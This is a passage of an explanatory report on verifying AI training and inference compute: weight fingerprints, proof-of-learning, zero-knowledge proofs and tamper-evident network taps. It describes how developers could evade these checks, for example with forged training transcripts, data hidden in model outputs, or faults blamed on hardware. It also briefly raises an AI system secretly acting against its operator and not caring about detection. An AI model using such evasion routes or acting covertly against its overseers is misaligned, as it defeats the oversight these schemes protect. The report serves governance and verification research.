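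Ansari argues that the protection doesn't have to be perfect if inspectors can detect tampering afterwards, a standard that nuclear inspectors also use. To hide half the compute of the hypothetical run, a developer could alter the meters on 5,000 of its 10,000 chips so that they reported nothing. Inspectors who checked ten chips at random would have about a one in a thousand chance of missing all the altered ones. This assumes that they can choose any chip and that tampering leaves visible traces. The calculation doesn't apply to a secret flaw in the firmware or a key stolen from the manufacturer, either of which could let someone falsify every report without opening a chip.

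### Readiness in 2026

Ansari rates a mechanism "near-term" if it needs engineering but no basic research, and "requires R&D" if it is plausible but has no working prototype.

| Mechanism | State of development | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Existing performance counters | Nvidia uses them to monitor efficiency across large fleets, without protection against a dishonest owner | Requires R&D as a secure meter |
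| Attestation of GPUs and their software | On the market for confidential computing | Near-term for uses of existing products; requires R&D to resist states |
| Security blocks | Circuit design on paper | Requires R&D |
| FlexHEG | Detailed design, and an early prototype that measures power | Requires R&D |
| Signed training records | Working prototype for simple TensorFlow tasks | Not rated as a separate mechanism |

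Ansari's rating may be a little harsh on FlexHEG, given the power-measuring prototype, but that device is still far from an interlock that tracks operations across a cluster. Designing new circuits into accelerators and replacing older accelerators would take years. Petrie and Aarne expect TEE-based software to be relatively quick to deploy and possibly secure enough for domestic regulation, where a developer would struggle to hide a major effort to break it. For agreements between states, they would use it only alongside other evidence, such as additional sensors and intelligence work, while more trustworthy hardware is developed.

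## Re-running samples of training and proving it in zero knowledge

A signed operation count shows how much work the chips did, and a signed hash shows which program they loaded, but neither shows that the chips did the training the developer declared. A verifier can test this by repeating some of the training, since the same starting weights, data and settings should produce the same new weights. Repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original, so the practical proposals repeat only a sample. Zero-knowledge proofs would allow a similar test without giving anyone else the weights or the data.

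### Weight fingerprints and training transcripts

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, designed a scheme for detecting large training runs that break a rule, even if a government is hiding them. It combines traces left on the chips with records kept by the developer:

1. At random moments, a chip's firmware briefly pauses the work and hashes the part of the model's weights in the chip's memory. The chip stores this fingerprint, or signs it and sends it to a server that the verifier trusts.
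2. The developer keeps a training transcript. It contains the settings, the random seed, the data in the order of use, and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals. At first the verifier receives only hashes of the transcript.
3. The verifier picks chips at random from a register of everything the developer owns. An inspector confirms each chip's serial number, reads its fingerprints and looks for signs of tampering.
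4. For every fingerprint, the developer names the transcript of the run that produced it.
5. The developer then brings the transcript itself to a computing facility that both sides trust and that has no connection to the outside. The facility checks the transcript against the hashes, repeats selected segments of the training and compares the results with the checkpoints.
6. If the transcript passes, agreed programs in the same facility can check whether the run obeyed the rules, for example by adding up its training compute. The verifier learns the results but never sees the data or weights.

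A fingerprint is strong evidence because one chip's share of the weights contains millions or billions of numbers, which depend on the data, the settings and the seed. A different run would practically never produce the same numbers. If the developer has no transcript that explains a fingerprint, the verifier has found a run that the developer didn't declare.

The verifier doesn't have to inspect many chips if the run used a large share of the developer's chips. In Shavit's examples, a chip records a fingerprint every ten days on average, so each chip in the hypothetical 29-day run would have a 95% chance of recording at least one. If the developer owned 100,000 chips and used 10,000 of them for the run, inspecting 24 at random would give a 90% chance of finding a fingerprint from the run.

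A longer run on fewer chips takes more inspections to catch. Shavit calculates that a run of 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, the same size as the hypothetical one, could take a year on 314 H100s at full speed. A 90% chance of catching it would require about 770 inspections a year if the developer owned 100,000 chips, and about 77,000 if it owned ten million. For a world stock of ten million faster chips, Shavit estimates that catching runs of about 10^25 FLOP would take 232,000 inspections a year. At 1,000 chips per inspector, that would require slightly fewer inspectors than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

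These figures apply only to runs that use at least twice the permitted compute. Shavit promises detection only for those runs, because a fingerprint taken before a run reaches the limit isn't evidence of a violation, since the developer could have stopped training there.

The firmware also has to know which part of the memory holds the weights, and this differs between training programs. Data-centre chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, and Shavit knows of no straightforward way for the firmware to recognise such work. Some chips would have to be exempt, and the scheme would provide no evidence of what those chips did. The scheme also depends on signed firmware, which has the weaknesses already described.

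### Proof-of-learning and its successors

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) introduced the idea of repeating selected segments of training, so that a developer could prove it had trained a model, for instance in an ownership dispute. The verifier first checks that the starting weights look random. It then picks pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, retrains from the first of each pair on the declared data, and measures how far the result is from the second. The segment passes if the distance is below a small tolerance.

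Jia and colleagues worried about forgers who would use less compute than honest training requires. A regulator faces a harder case, because a developer hiding a forbidden run knows exactly how it trained the model and might use twice the original compute to produce a convincing false account. Even forgeries that use less compute than honest training have proved difficult to prevent. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) cites several studies in which researchers produced false records that passed proof-of-learning checks.

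Shavit defines what a regulator would need instead. The check must run efficiently and nearly always accept a true transcript, and producing a false transcript that passes must take more than a set amount of compute. Shavit leaves open the problem of finding a method that provably does this.

Some rules would make forgery harder in the meantime. If the developer commits to its data and settings before training, it can't adapt them to fingerprints that don't exist yet. If it has to generate the starting weights from a short seed with a public formula, the verifier can confirm that they were random. The verifier can also keep some of its tests secret, as nuclear inspectors do. But committing to the data in advance is difficult in reinforcement learning, where the model learns from its own scored attempts and so produces much of its training data during training.

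Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, treat re-running training as the ground truth but consider it too computationally demanding for more than a few segments. They add less demanding tests that can be run on every segment, such as looking for unusual jumps in the weights or in the model's error on held-out data. Their approach also assumes that a model temporarily fits recent training data unusually well, which would let a verifier test whether it trained on the declared data. According to Srivastava and colleagues, this procedure resists several known attacks on proof-of-learning. They object that the assumption may not always hold and that the method covers only supervised learning, in which the data supply the correct answers.

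### How many segments to repeat

Suppose the developer divides the hypothetical run into 10,000 equal segments. Each covers 1.5 billion tokens and takes the full cluster about four minutes. If a share f of the segments is false and the verifier repeats k segments chosen at random, the probability of finding at least one false segment is:

P = 1 − (1 − f)^k

For f = 1%, each sample has a 99% chance of missing. The chance that all 299 samples miss is 0.99^299, or just under 5%.

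| False segments | Samples for 95% detection | Share of the original compute | Time on 1,000 H100s at 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 (30%) | 9 | 0.09% | 6 hours |
| 1,000 (10%) | 29 | 0.3% | 20 hours |
| 100 (1%) | 299 | 3% | 9 days |
| 10 (0.1%) | 2,995 | 30% | 87 days |

The formula allows the verifier to draw the same segment twice, so it slightly overstates the number needed when the sample is large.

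The number of samples needed depends on the share of false segments and hardly at all on the total number of segments. If the developer divided the run into only 1,000 segments, the verifier would still need about 299 samples to detect a false share of 1%, but re-running them would take about 30% of the original compute. Shorter segments reduce the compute needed for the check but require more checkpoints. If the developer saves 12 bytes per parameter, enough for the weights and the records a common training method keeps for each one, one checkpoint takes about 1.3 terabytes, and 10,000 take 13 petabytes.

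This arithmetic assumes that the developer commits to the whole transcript before learning which segments the verifier will choose, that the choice is random, and that every false segment fails when repeated and every honest one passes. The false share must also be large enough to find. If only one of 10,000 segments is false, a sample of 299 has a 3% chance of including it, and that segment can misrepresent more than its own share of the run. The low-compute tests that Choi and colleagues apply to every segment are therefore an important supplement to sampling.

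Even under ideal conditions, the verifier samples only from the transcript it received. If the developer left a run out of the transcript, repeating all 10,000 declared segments wouldn't reveal it. Shavit's scheme relies on fingerprints to find omitted work, because the verifier collects them from the chips. Without fingerprints, the verifier would have to account for the chips' time in some other way.

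### Why honest re-runs give different numbers

Computers round their results, so the order of addition can affect the total. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it adds them in that order, 1.00 + 0.004 rounds back to 1.00, and adding the second 0.004 gives 1.00 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01.

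A GPU divides each large calculation among thousands of parallel threads. Different types of GPU divide it differently because they have different numbers of processing units and different memory, so the last digits of their results differ. These differences grow during training because each step starts from the result of the previous one. Srivastava and colleagues could repeat a run exactly on the same type of GPU, but on other types they got a different model, even with the same software, data order, random seed and settings meant to ensure repeatable results.

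A verifier can allow for these differences with a tolerance, as in proof-of-learning. But a narrow tolerance would fail honest developers, and a wide one could let forgeries pass. Srivastava and colleagues instead removed the differences by having the trainer calculate with more digits than the model needs and round after each layer. Rounding eliminates nearly all the differences, since they begin in the last digits. A few values lie so close to the boundary between two rounded numbers that one chip would round up and another down. For these, the trainer records the direction of rounding, and the auditor copies it.

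They tested the method on three types of Nvidia GPU, with an image model of 23 million parameters and a language model of 117 million. Trainer and auditor obtained identical weights every time. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, and auditing 1.3 to 1.7 times. The auditor needed about 20 to 25 of the recorded rounding decisions per step, but the trainer couldn't predict which ones, so it had to store far more.

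That storage would be a serious obstacle for a large model. For the small language model, the log took at least 18 megabytes per step of 512 tokens. At that rate, training on 15 trillion tokens would produce a log of more than 500 petabytes, and a larger model would need more storage per token. The developer would also have to calculate with more precise numbers than the 16-bit or 8-bit ones normally used for large models, which would slow the chips down.

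Exact agreement makes disputes easier to settle. Each side arranges the hashes of its checkpoints in a tree, in which each higher hash covers the two below it. If the top hashes differ, the two sides follow the disagreement down the tree to the first checkpoint that doesn't match. With 10,000 checkpoints, this takes about 14 comparisons. A judge then has to repeat only the segment of training that led to that checkpoint to see who is wrong. But the auditor must first repeat the entire run to build its own tree.

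Another approach is to use the same type of chip on both sides and fix the order of its operations. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, measured the effect on training speed using eight H100s and a model with 7 billion parameters. Exact repeatability slowed training by 1.6% with texts of 2,048 tokens, 3.9% with 4,096 and 8.2% with 8,192. The 8.2% slowdown would add about two and a half days to the hypothetical run. The trusted facility would also need the developer's type of chip, which is a problem if the verifier suspects the manufacturer.

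Hardware faults also complicate verification because chips occasionally produce a wrong result without reporting an error. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite rates of about one such error per 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours. At those rates, the hypothetical run of 7.03 million chip-hours would produce between 70 and 700 errors, affecting up to 7% of the segments. A verifier that repeated 299 segments of an honest run and required an exact match could find between 2 and 21 failures. One mismatch therefore wouldn't prove cheating, and a dishonest developer could blame faulty hardware. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list distinguishing cheating from hardware faults as an unsolved problem.

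### What a zero-knowledge proof of training shows

Re-execution always requires someone to handle the developer's weights and data, even if only inside a sealed facility. With a zero-knowledge proof, the weights and data never leave the developer. The developer commits to the data and the starting weights, runs a training step, commits to the new weights and generates a proof. Anyone who has the commitments can use the proof to confirm, usually within seconds, that the declared step leads from the old weights to the new ones.

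The weights, the data and all intermediate results stay secret. In many systems the verifier still has to know the model's architecture, which a leading developer may also want to protect. The guarantee is mathematical and doesn't require trusting a chip manufacturer, so the method is attractive for agreements between rival states.

The proof covers only the statement the two sides have written down. It doesn't show when the calculation took place, which chips performed it or what else those chips did. Some "proofs of training" don't concern the training process at all. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the developer commits to a finished model, the auditor chooses some texts, and the developer proves the model's score on them. This could confirm a claim about the model's abilities, but it doesn't show how much compute went into training.

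### Why proving costs more than computing

Checking a calculation can take much less work than doing it. Suppose the developer multiplies a table with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) by a table with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and reports a result with rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The verifier picks two random numbers, say 1 and 2. It multiplies the entries in each row of the second table by these numbers and adds them, getting 5 × 1 + 6 × 2 = 17 and 7 × 1 + 8 × 2 = 23. Combining the rows of the first table with 17 and 23 in the same way gives 63 and 143. The verifier then combines the rows of the reported result with 1 and 2, and again gets 63 and 143. If the developer had reported 23 in place of 22, the first number would have been 65 rather than 63. For tables with thousands of rows and columns, this check takes thousands of times less work than the multiplication.

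Proof systems for neural networks mostly use a related method called sumcheck, which reduces a sum of a billion terms to about 30 short rounds of questions and answers. The verifier therefore has little work to do, but the developer has an enormous amount, for reasons that *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains.

One reason is that these checks need exact arithmetic. With rounding, the two sides of the comparison would differ slightly even for an honest developer. Current systems therefore convert the model to whole numbers and calculate with remainders after division by a large prime. Some use 256-bit numbers, for which GPU circuits built for 8-bit and 16-bit multiplication are of little use. Conversion also changes the calculation, so the proof describes a whole-number version of the training step rather than exactly what the GPUs did.

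The proof must also cover every intermediate value. For one fine-tuning step of a 7-billion-parameter model, the prover's software allocates about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total. The step fits on an 80-gigabyte card only because the software processes the layers one at a time. The developer then has to commit to these values, which is slow. One hash-based system took 463 seconds on a server processor to commit to about a gigabyte of data and prove a statement about it.

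Xia and colleagues measured six proof systems and found that no single operation accounted for most of the time in all of them, so faster hardware for one operation won't be enough. Proving a fine-tuning step for a 13-billion-parameter model needed more memory than a 40-gigabyte card has, and took 327 seconds on an 80-gigabyte card.

### Measured costs so far

Early systems could prove only very small training tasks. Srivastava and colleagues report that a 2023 system by Garg and colleagues took 72 seconds for one pass of logistic regression, a simple statistical model. In 2024, a system called Kaizen proved one training step of an image classifier with 10 million parameters. The proof took 22 minutes according to Srivastava and colleagues, or about 15 according to Liang and colleagues. With their own method, Srivastava and colleagues could train or audit a comparable step in 6 seconds.

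The largest step proved so far is in *VeriLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which proved one step of LoRA fine-tuning for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters in 122 to 249 seconds. The verifier could check each proof in under four seconds. The figure of 13 billion is somewhat misleading, because LoRA freezes the original weights and trains only a small set of additional ones. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a faster system of the same kind but, according to Xia and colleagues, doesn't report the model's size.

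| Work proved | Size of model | Time to prove |
|---|---|---|
| One pass of logistic regression (2023) | 1,024 input features | 72 seconds, including training |
| One step of an image classifier, Kaizen (2024) | 10 million parameters | 15 or 22 minutes |
| One LoRA step, *VeriLoRA* (2025) | 3–13 billion parameters, mostly frozen | 122–249 seconds |
| One LoRA step, *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) | Not reported | 17–31 seconds |
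| One LoRA step, measured by Xia and colleagues (2026) | 13 billion parameters, mostly frozen | 327 seconds |
| Score of a finished model, *zkLLMPoT* (2026) | 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds, for the main operations only |

The systems differ in hardware, security and input length, so their times aren't directly comparable. The models they handle grew from 10 million parameters to billions within about a year, but nobody has proved a training step that updates all the weights of a large language model.

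Proving such a step would take more computation than the LoRA figures suggest. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged, so the developer can commit to them once and reuse the commitment. In full training, every weight changes at every step, so each step needs a new commitment. For one model with 13 billion parameters, Liao and colleagues took 554 seconds to compute the commitment, more than twice as long as they took to prove the step.

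According to Xia and colleagues, proving a LoRA step takes about a thousand times as long as running it. At that ratio, proving the whole hypothetical run on the same cluster would take about 80 years. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* estimated a factor of about 500,000 for training, which would mean 40,000 years.

Proving only a sample of training steps reduces the total overhead. If each step took one second, the run would have 2.53 million steps, and a verifier could ask for proofs of 299 of them. If proving a step took 1,000 times as much compute as running it, those proofs would take about 12% of the run's compute. At 500,000 times, they would take 59 times as much compute as the run. Whether sampled proofs are practical therefore depends on which of these factors is closer to the actual overhead for full training.

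### A blueprint for proofs within 36 months

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that a better design would make proofs affordable even for the largest models. They estimate that a working proof of concept would add a single-digit percentage to the cost of training and could be ready for deployment in about 36 months, or by mid-2029 counting from the paper's publication in June 2026.

Before training, the developer commits to the architecture, the data, the starting weights and any promised limits, such as a maximum number of operations. At every step, the GPUs hash six intermediate tables in each layer, and a separate device records the traffic between servers. Once the developer can no longer change these records, the verifier picks a step or part of one. The developer reruns it on its own GPUs and passes the results to a proof program, which checks them against the hashes.

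The proof program also uses sampling. It recalculates 4,605 random entries in a table of results, which cuts the work by a factor of roughly 100,000 compared with checking every entry. If 1% of the entries are wrong, the chance of missing all of them is about one in 10^20. The program also reproduces the GPUs' arithmetic, including the rounding, so the developer wouldn't have to convert the model to whole numbers.

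This design suits compute thresholds well because each proof carries a running total of operations, and the developer can't produce a valid proof once the total exceeds the declared maximum. The program calculates the total from the committed architecture, so in principle it could leave out recomputed activations, which a counter on the chip would include.

For a model with 405 billion parameters, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect the proof of a full training step to take about seven hours on 1,024 GPUs and cost $14,000. They suggest 10,000 proofs of single operations, 600 larger partial proofs and ten proofs of full steps, which would cost about $326,000 in total, or 0.33% of a $100 million training budget. Most of the projected overhead of 2–10% comes from making the training exactly repeatable.

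The repeatability figure is also the best-supported part of the estimate, although it comes from a much smaller model on eight chips. The figure rises with text length and reached 8.2% at 8,192 tokens, so longer texts could push the total above 10%. The measurements also leave out tensor parallelism, a common technique that splits each layer across several chips. The existing settings that make its communication repeatable cut bandwidth by 64% or 89%. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose writing new software for this and expect little effect on total training time.

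The proving costs assume that each GPU can handle a million elementary checks per second, which the paper concedes may be optimistic. They also assume that a step processes only 2,048 tokens. A cluster of 16,384 H100s at 40% utilisation would process about 2.7 million tokens in a one-second step, and the update to each weight is a sum over all those tokens. At the blueprint's cost per operation, proving a full step would then take nearly 40 times as much work and cost more than $500,000, unless the program also sampled the tokens. The ten full-step proofs alone would use about 5% of the budget.

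Storage limits which training steps the verifier can challenge. The blueprint sets aside storage for the weights of the last 100 steps, which take up 81 terabytes. At one second per step, these cover less than two minutes of training. To answer a challenge about an earlier step, the developer would have to keep far more data or repeat the training from an older checkpoint.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues are open about how much is missing and list thirteen unsolved problems.

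| Area | Open problems | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|
| Proof methods | 3 | Nobody has proved the backward pass of a full language model in the GPUs' own arithmetic |
| Repeatable arithmetic | 2 | One part of the backward pass runs 23–82% slower in repeatable form; each type of chip needs its own rules |
| Evidence from hardware | 4 | Matching recorded traffic to the training data; seeing traffic inside a server; telling faults from cheating |
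| Other kinds of training | 3 | Mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning, and runs across several data centres |
| Software | 1 | Translating ordinary training code into the formal description that the proof uses |

They consider the backward pass the greatest risk, because a fundamental obstacle there would force them to redesign the whole protocol. Their first target is a model with a million parameters, 110,000 times smaller than the hypothetical one.

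Independent measurements also give reason for caution. The blueprint relies on hash-based proofs, and Xia and colleagues found no such prover that could handle a large language model end to end. One of the other systems they tested failed on a 7-billion-parameter model in every configuration they tried, even though it only had to prove inference.

The claim of 36 months and single-digit overhead is therefore a research target, and a regulator shouldn't plan on it yet. Success with the backward pass of a small model would make the claim considerably more credible. Even then, the first version would cover only the pre-training of dense models in a single data centre. It would leave out reinforcement learning and mixture-of-experts models, and some of the largest models already use mixture-of-experts designs.

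## Recording network traffic when no chip is trusted by both sides

Two rival states have no chip that both would trust, because each suspects manufacturers that answer to the other's government. This weakens signed operation counts as evidence, and even a facility that repeats sampled training segments needs processors that both sides trust. Zero-knowledge proofs would remove the problem, but they aren't ready for large models.

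*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes recording what enters and leaves the machines instead of relying on their own reports. The paper is a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. Cankaya published it to invite corrections, and readers have offered several.

Inspecting a finished chip can't establish whether it is safe. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip in a way that is nearly impossible to find, even with an electron microscope. In nuclear arms control, researchers spent three decades trying to build electronic instruments that both sides of a treaty could trust, and according to Cankaya they succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Cankaya therefore recommends giving low priority to building accelerators that two rivals can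 both trust.

### Separating capture from evaluation

Cankaya divides verification into two jobs. Simple devices capture evidence all the time, and more powerful computers later evaluate a small part of it in a sealed room.

The capture devices are network taps, which copy the traffic on a data-centre link. Stock exchanges already use them, and Deutsche Börse uses 60 to record trading traffic in Frankfurt. In Cankaya's design, the tap hashes the traffic and the verifier receives only the hashes, which serve as commitments. The prover keeps the traffic, which contains customer data and trade secrets. The tap's circuits are fixed and never interpret the content, so an attacker has very few ways to compromise it. Evaluation needs complicated software, which is harder to secure, but the equipment for it might fill only three server racks, which guards could watch closely.

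Each side relies on its own electronics and observes everything the other side's devices send. The devices communicate by optical fibre, and a splitter gives both sides an identical copy of each signal. The simplest splitter is two glass fibres fused together. It has no electronics in which to hide anything, and an inspector can examine it under a microscope.

| Part | Who relies on it | How the other side protects itself |
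|---|---|---|
| Taps that hash the traffic | Verifier | The prover gets a copy of every hash and recomputes it |
| Relay that retransmits the hashes | Prover | The verifier compares the relay's output with what the tap sent |
| Evaluation computers | Each side relies on its own | No result leaves the room unless the computers agree |
| Splitters, one-way links and enclosures | Both | Both sides inspect them |

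The relay is there because a dishonest tap could send correct hashes and still hide a signal in the light that carries them. The relay converts the light into an electrical signal and sends out new light on its own schedule.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose that in March a customer asks a chatbot to summarise a contract, and that the chatbot runs in a data centre with taps.

1. The request reaches a group of a few hundred accelerators over a tapped link, and the answer goes back the same way.
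2. The tap hashes the traffic in groups of packets, the small units in which networks carry data. It can't tell where the request begins or ends, so it hashes it along with logins, file transfers and other customers' traffic.
3. The hashes pass through the relay, and both sides store them and note when they arrived.
4. The prover recomputes the hashes from its own copy of the traffic to confirm that the tap sent nothing else. It stores the traffic and writes a manifest, a list of what each group of hashes contains.
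5. In June, the verifier picks some hashes at random, including those of the request, and sends its selection into the sealed room over a one-way link.
6. The prover supplies the matching traffic and whatever is needed to repeat the computation, such as the model's weights and the software versions.
7. Separate computers belonging to the prover, the verifier and a third party check the traffic against the hashes and reassemble the request. Each runs the declared model again and compares the answer with the recorded one.
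8. The computers check the request against the agreement's rules, for instance whether the model was on a list of approved models.
9. If the computers agree, they release an answer in a form that both sides settled beforehand. For a request that complied, this may be no more than the hashes that passed.

If the prover can't produce traffic that matches a hash, it fails the check outright. If the model gives a different answer the second time, either the prover described the work falsely or something broke. If the computers' results differ, nothing leaves the room and both sides investigate. A compromised computer could be set up to cause a mismatch that signals a single yes or no to the outside, so the two sides also agree on how many mismatches they will tolerate.

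Repeating the work of a large model takes fast accelerators, which are too complex for either side to secure fully. Cankaya proposes putting each accelerator under the control of a small, simple computer. This computer sends the accelerator the inputs but not the recorded answer, so a compromised accelerator can't return the expected answer without doing the work. The small computer then compares the accelerator's answer with the recorded one.

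Separating the two jobs also lets the verifier re-examine the March traffic years later with better software. A cheat would have to evade detection methods that didn't exist when the cheating took place. This requires the prover to store its traffic for as long as the agreement specifies.

Taps record only data that moves, so Cankaya adds an optional test of what the machines hold in memory. The verifier asks for a random piece of data that a server should contain and times the reply. A server reads its own memory in roughly 100 nanoseconds, while fetching the data from another server takes at least ten times as long. The verifier could also fill the memory with random data and query it to show that no room remained for anything else. As far as Cankaya knows, nobody has used such timing to tell one server's memory from another's over a data-centre network.

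### Why training is harder to record

The design suits inference better than training. A few hundred accelerators can answer requests by themselves, and most of the data needed to identify their work is text. In training, all the accelerators exchange enormous tables of numbers throughout the run, so either the monitored area has to cover the whole cluster or taps have to record the much faster links between the chips. Cankaya proposes sampling those links at random, and the engineering firm Amodo Design is still investigating whether splitters work at such speeds under realistic conditions.

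Taps at the edge of the hypothetical cluster would record tens of terabytes of training data going in and, 29 days later, about 220 gigabytes of finished weights coming out. To show that the data produced those weights, an auditor would have to repeat the entire run. The auditor could check a sample of the run instead only if the developer also committed to checkpoints during training, as in Shavit's scheme.

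Even then, repeating the stretch after a checkpoint could occupy the whole data centre, according to *If you can't trust, then verify*, which explains the design in plain language and which Cankaya reviewed in draft. Its author speculates that a newer way of training might help, in which developers divide a cluster into islands that exchange results only occasionally. An auditor might then repeat the work of a single island.

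Cankaya discussed the problem with readers in the LessWrong comments on *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* and suggested verifying inference first. Auditors would examine finished models until training verification is ready. The most complete design for rival states therefore can't yet check training compute, the number on which compute thresholds depend.

One reader asked whether the design rules out training across several data centres, since the links between them carry a lot of data and are hard to secure. Cankaya called this a tricky case but expects larger clusters to make such training unnecessary. If they don't, the two sides could treat each cluster separately and sample the links between them.

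### Targets for cost and speed

Cankaya wants a system that operators can add to the AI hardware they already have. It should cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. Deployment should take weeks or months and use parts that suppliers already make. Software should screen millions of workloads a day with as little human inspection as possible.

These are aims, and no result supports them yet. Nobody has built the whole system, so nobody has measured its cost or how long it takes to install. Cankaya's cost estimate for the taps assumes that total traffic is at most about a hundred times the traffic from customers' requests and answers, but the draft lists the real mix of traffic as an open question. It also leaves open how to install the taps securely and how to power them.

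The target of weeks or months appears to cover installing finished equipment, but not developing and testing it. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, predicts that verifying AI work in data centres could become possible "within a few years" if governments make a serious effort. One scheme it describes needs purpose-built verification hardware and a data centre that both sides have verified, which Cankaya's design tries to do without.

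The taps are also useless if data can leave by another route, so guards, cameras and sensors would have to watch the building, its cables and everyone who enters. Cankaya thinks defenders can realistically keep the data rate of hidden signals, such as radio emissions, below kilobits per second but can't eliminate them.

### The Secure Gateway Device

A companion paper, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026), describes the capture stage in more detail. It specifies a Secure Gateway Device for the links between a data centre and the outside world. The device hashes the content of every packet that enters or leaves.

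Packet headers hold addresses and other delivery details. Some header fields can take almost any value, so a sender could hide a message in them. The device overwrites these fields with random numbers that the two sides generate together. Each side commits to a number, then both reveal their numbers and the device combines them, so neither side controls the result. The device also holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, which removes most of the information that their timing could carry.

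Cankaya and colleagues estimate the amount of data for a hypothetical data centre with 100,000 H100-generation GPUs, each producing 2,000 tokens a second. They assume every token leaves in its own packet, with about 200 bytes of text around it.

| Quantity | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Tokens leaving the data centre | 200 million per second |
| Outgoing traffic | 40 gigabytes per second |
| Traffic the prover stores in a year | 1,260 petabytes |
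| Hashes the verifier stores in a year | 200 petabytes |
| Hard drives for the prover's records | About €22.5 million |

They estimate that storage would cost less than 1% as much as such a data centre. This covers only the drives for a single copy, but the assumptions about traffic are deliberately pessimistic. Packing several tokens into each packet and compressing the records would considerably reduce the volume.

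Hashing 100 packets at a time would cut the verifier's share from 200 petabytes to 2. But larger groups take longer to check, because the evaluation computers have to reproduce everything that a hash covers, so checking a single hash of a month's traffic would mean repeating a month's work. Very small groups endanger the prover's secrets, because a verifier could hash every likely short phrase until one matched. Cankaya and colleagues suggest at least ten tokens per packet, or groups of about 100 packets.

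So far they have run only a Python simulation, which handled about 39 megabits a second. The data centre in their estimate would send out roughly 8,000 times as much. They have good reason to expect that hardware can close this gap. Other researchers have built devices that clean packet headers at 100 gigabits a second, and a configurable chip costing about $4,000 could compute all the hashes using a fraction of its circuits. They estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. But nobody has combined the parts into one device or had specialists try to defeat it.

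The gateway is meant to keep the results of hidden work from leaving the data centre, but it doesn't stop anyone from running that work. Its largest remaining weakness is that the AI's answers could carry hidden data. If repeating a computation doesn't give exactly the same answer, the evaluation computers have to tolerate small differences, which could contain that data. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs could leak about 40 megabits a second this way, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Making computations exactly repeatable would remove most of this weakness.

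Cankaya argues that exact repetition is practical for inference if the prover records the type of chip, the weights, the software versions, how it divided the work among chips, and how many requests it processed together. Only the last changes from moment to moment. One LessWrong reader objected that every software component would have to behave identically at all times, that any update could break this, and that operators would then move serious work to machines without monitoring. Cankaya replied that widely used inference programs already give identical results under fixed conditions. The reader accepted this for inference but said that training was harder, since exact repetition isn't the default there.

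### A cheat who must never be caught

Cankaya doesn't try to make hidden work impossible. The design assumes a covert adversary, a cheat who will break the rules only if it expects to stay undetected. The term comes from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell. Such an adversary holds back when

p × L > G

where p is the probability of detection, L the loss from being caught and G the gain from cheating. If exposure would cost a state twenty times what it could gain, any detection probability above 5% is enough to deter it.

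This assumption makes the verifier's task much easier. A covert cheater has to escape every random check and every other monitoring device each time it breaks the rules, whereas a hacker who doesn't mind being noticed can keep trying attacks until one works. The cheater can't switch off a tap either, because the verifier would notice that the hashes had stopped.

The argument has limits. A state can practise on a replica of the equipment and attack the real one only once it has a reliable method. A state that has decided to leave the agreement may no longer care about exposure, and L is small if the other side is unwilling to impose any penalty. A LessWrong reader added that the cheat might be an AI system acting against its operator's wishes. Such a system might place no value on what happens after it is caught, in which case the threat of detection wouldn't deter it.

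### When a failed check may be a fault

Deterrence also depends on distinguishing cheating from accidents. A hash that doesn't match may result from a violation, a stray particle that changed a number in memory, or a mistake in the evaluation software. Cankaya calls this the attribution problem. The verifier can't treat every mismatch as a violation, because false accusations would soon destroy the agreement, but if it accepts every excuse, a cheat can blame the hardware.

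The problem is more serious for some rules than for others. Whether a model is on an approved list has a definite answer, but deciding whether someone used an approved model for a banned purpose, such as fraud, requires judgement. Cankaya would give this task to "inspector agents", AI programs that read the reconstructed requests. If the verifier checked 10,000 requests a day and its inspector agents wrongly flagged one in a thousand, they would raise ten false alarms a day, or 3,650 a year, and an alarm for a real violation would look the same as the false ones.

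Two LessWrong readers doubted that such a detector would deter cheating. One expected inspector agents to raise so many false alarms that a cheat could persuade the verifier to ignore them, and contrasted these agents with a hard limit on FLOP or a list of approved models. The other called attribution the least-specified part of the proposal and argued that the detector's own error rate limits what any later investigation can establish. This reader considered capturing the evidence an engineering problem but couldn't see what anyone would build to solve attribution.

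Cankaya proposes testing the system beforehand to learn which false alarms are typical. The two sides would also agree on a series of steps, each disclosing more, to determine whether a failure was due to error or malice. The draft doesn't say what those steps are. *If you can't trust, then verify* suggests that a neutral third party's computer in the sealed room could assess how serious a failure is, or that a team of people could come to examine the data.

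The verifier could also judge the failure rate instead of each failure. If honest data centres fail one check in 10,000, the verifier would have reason to investigate one that fails one in 100. A cheat could still hide within the normal rate, but only by keeping its violations about as rare as ordinary faults. This works for exact comparisons, where faults should be rare, but much less well for judgements about use, and for training, where undetected hardware errors could affect up to 7% of the segments in the hypothetical run.

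### Whether a FLOP count is enough

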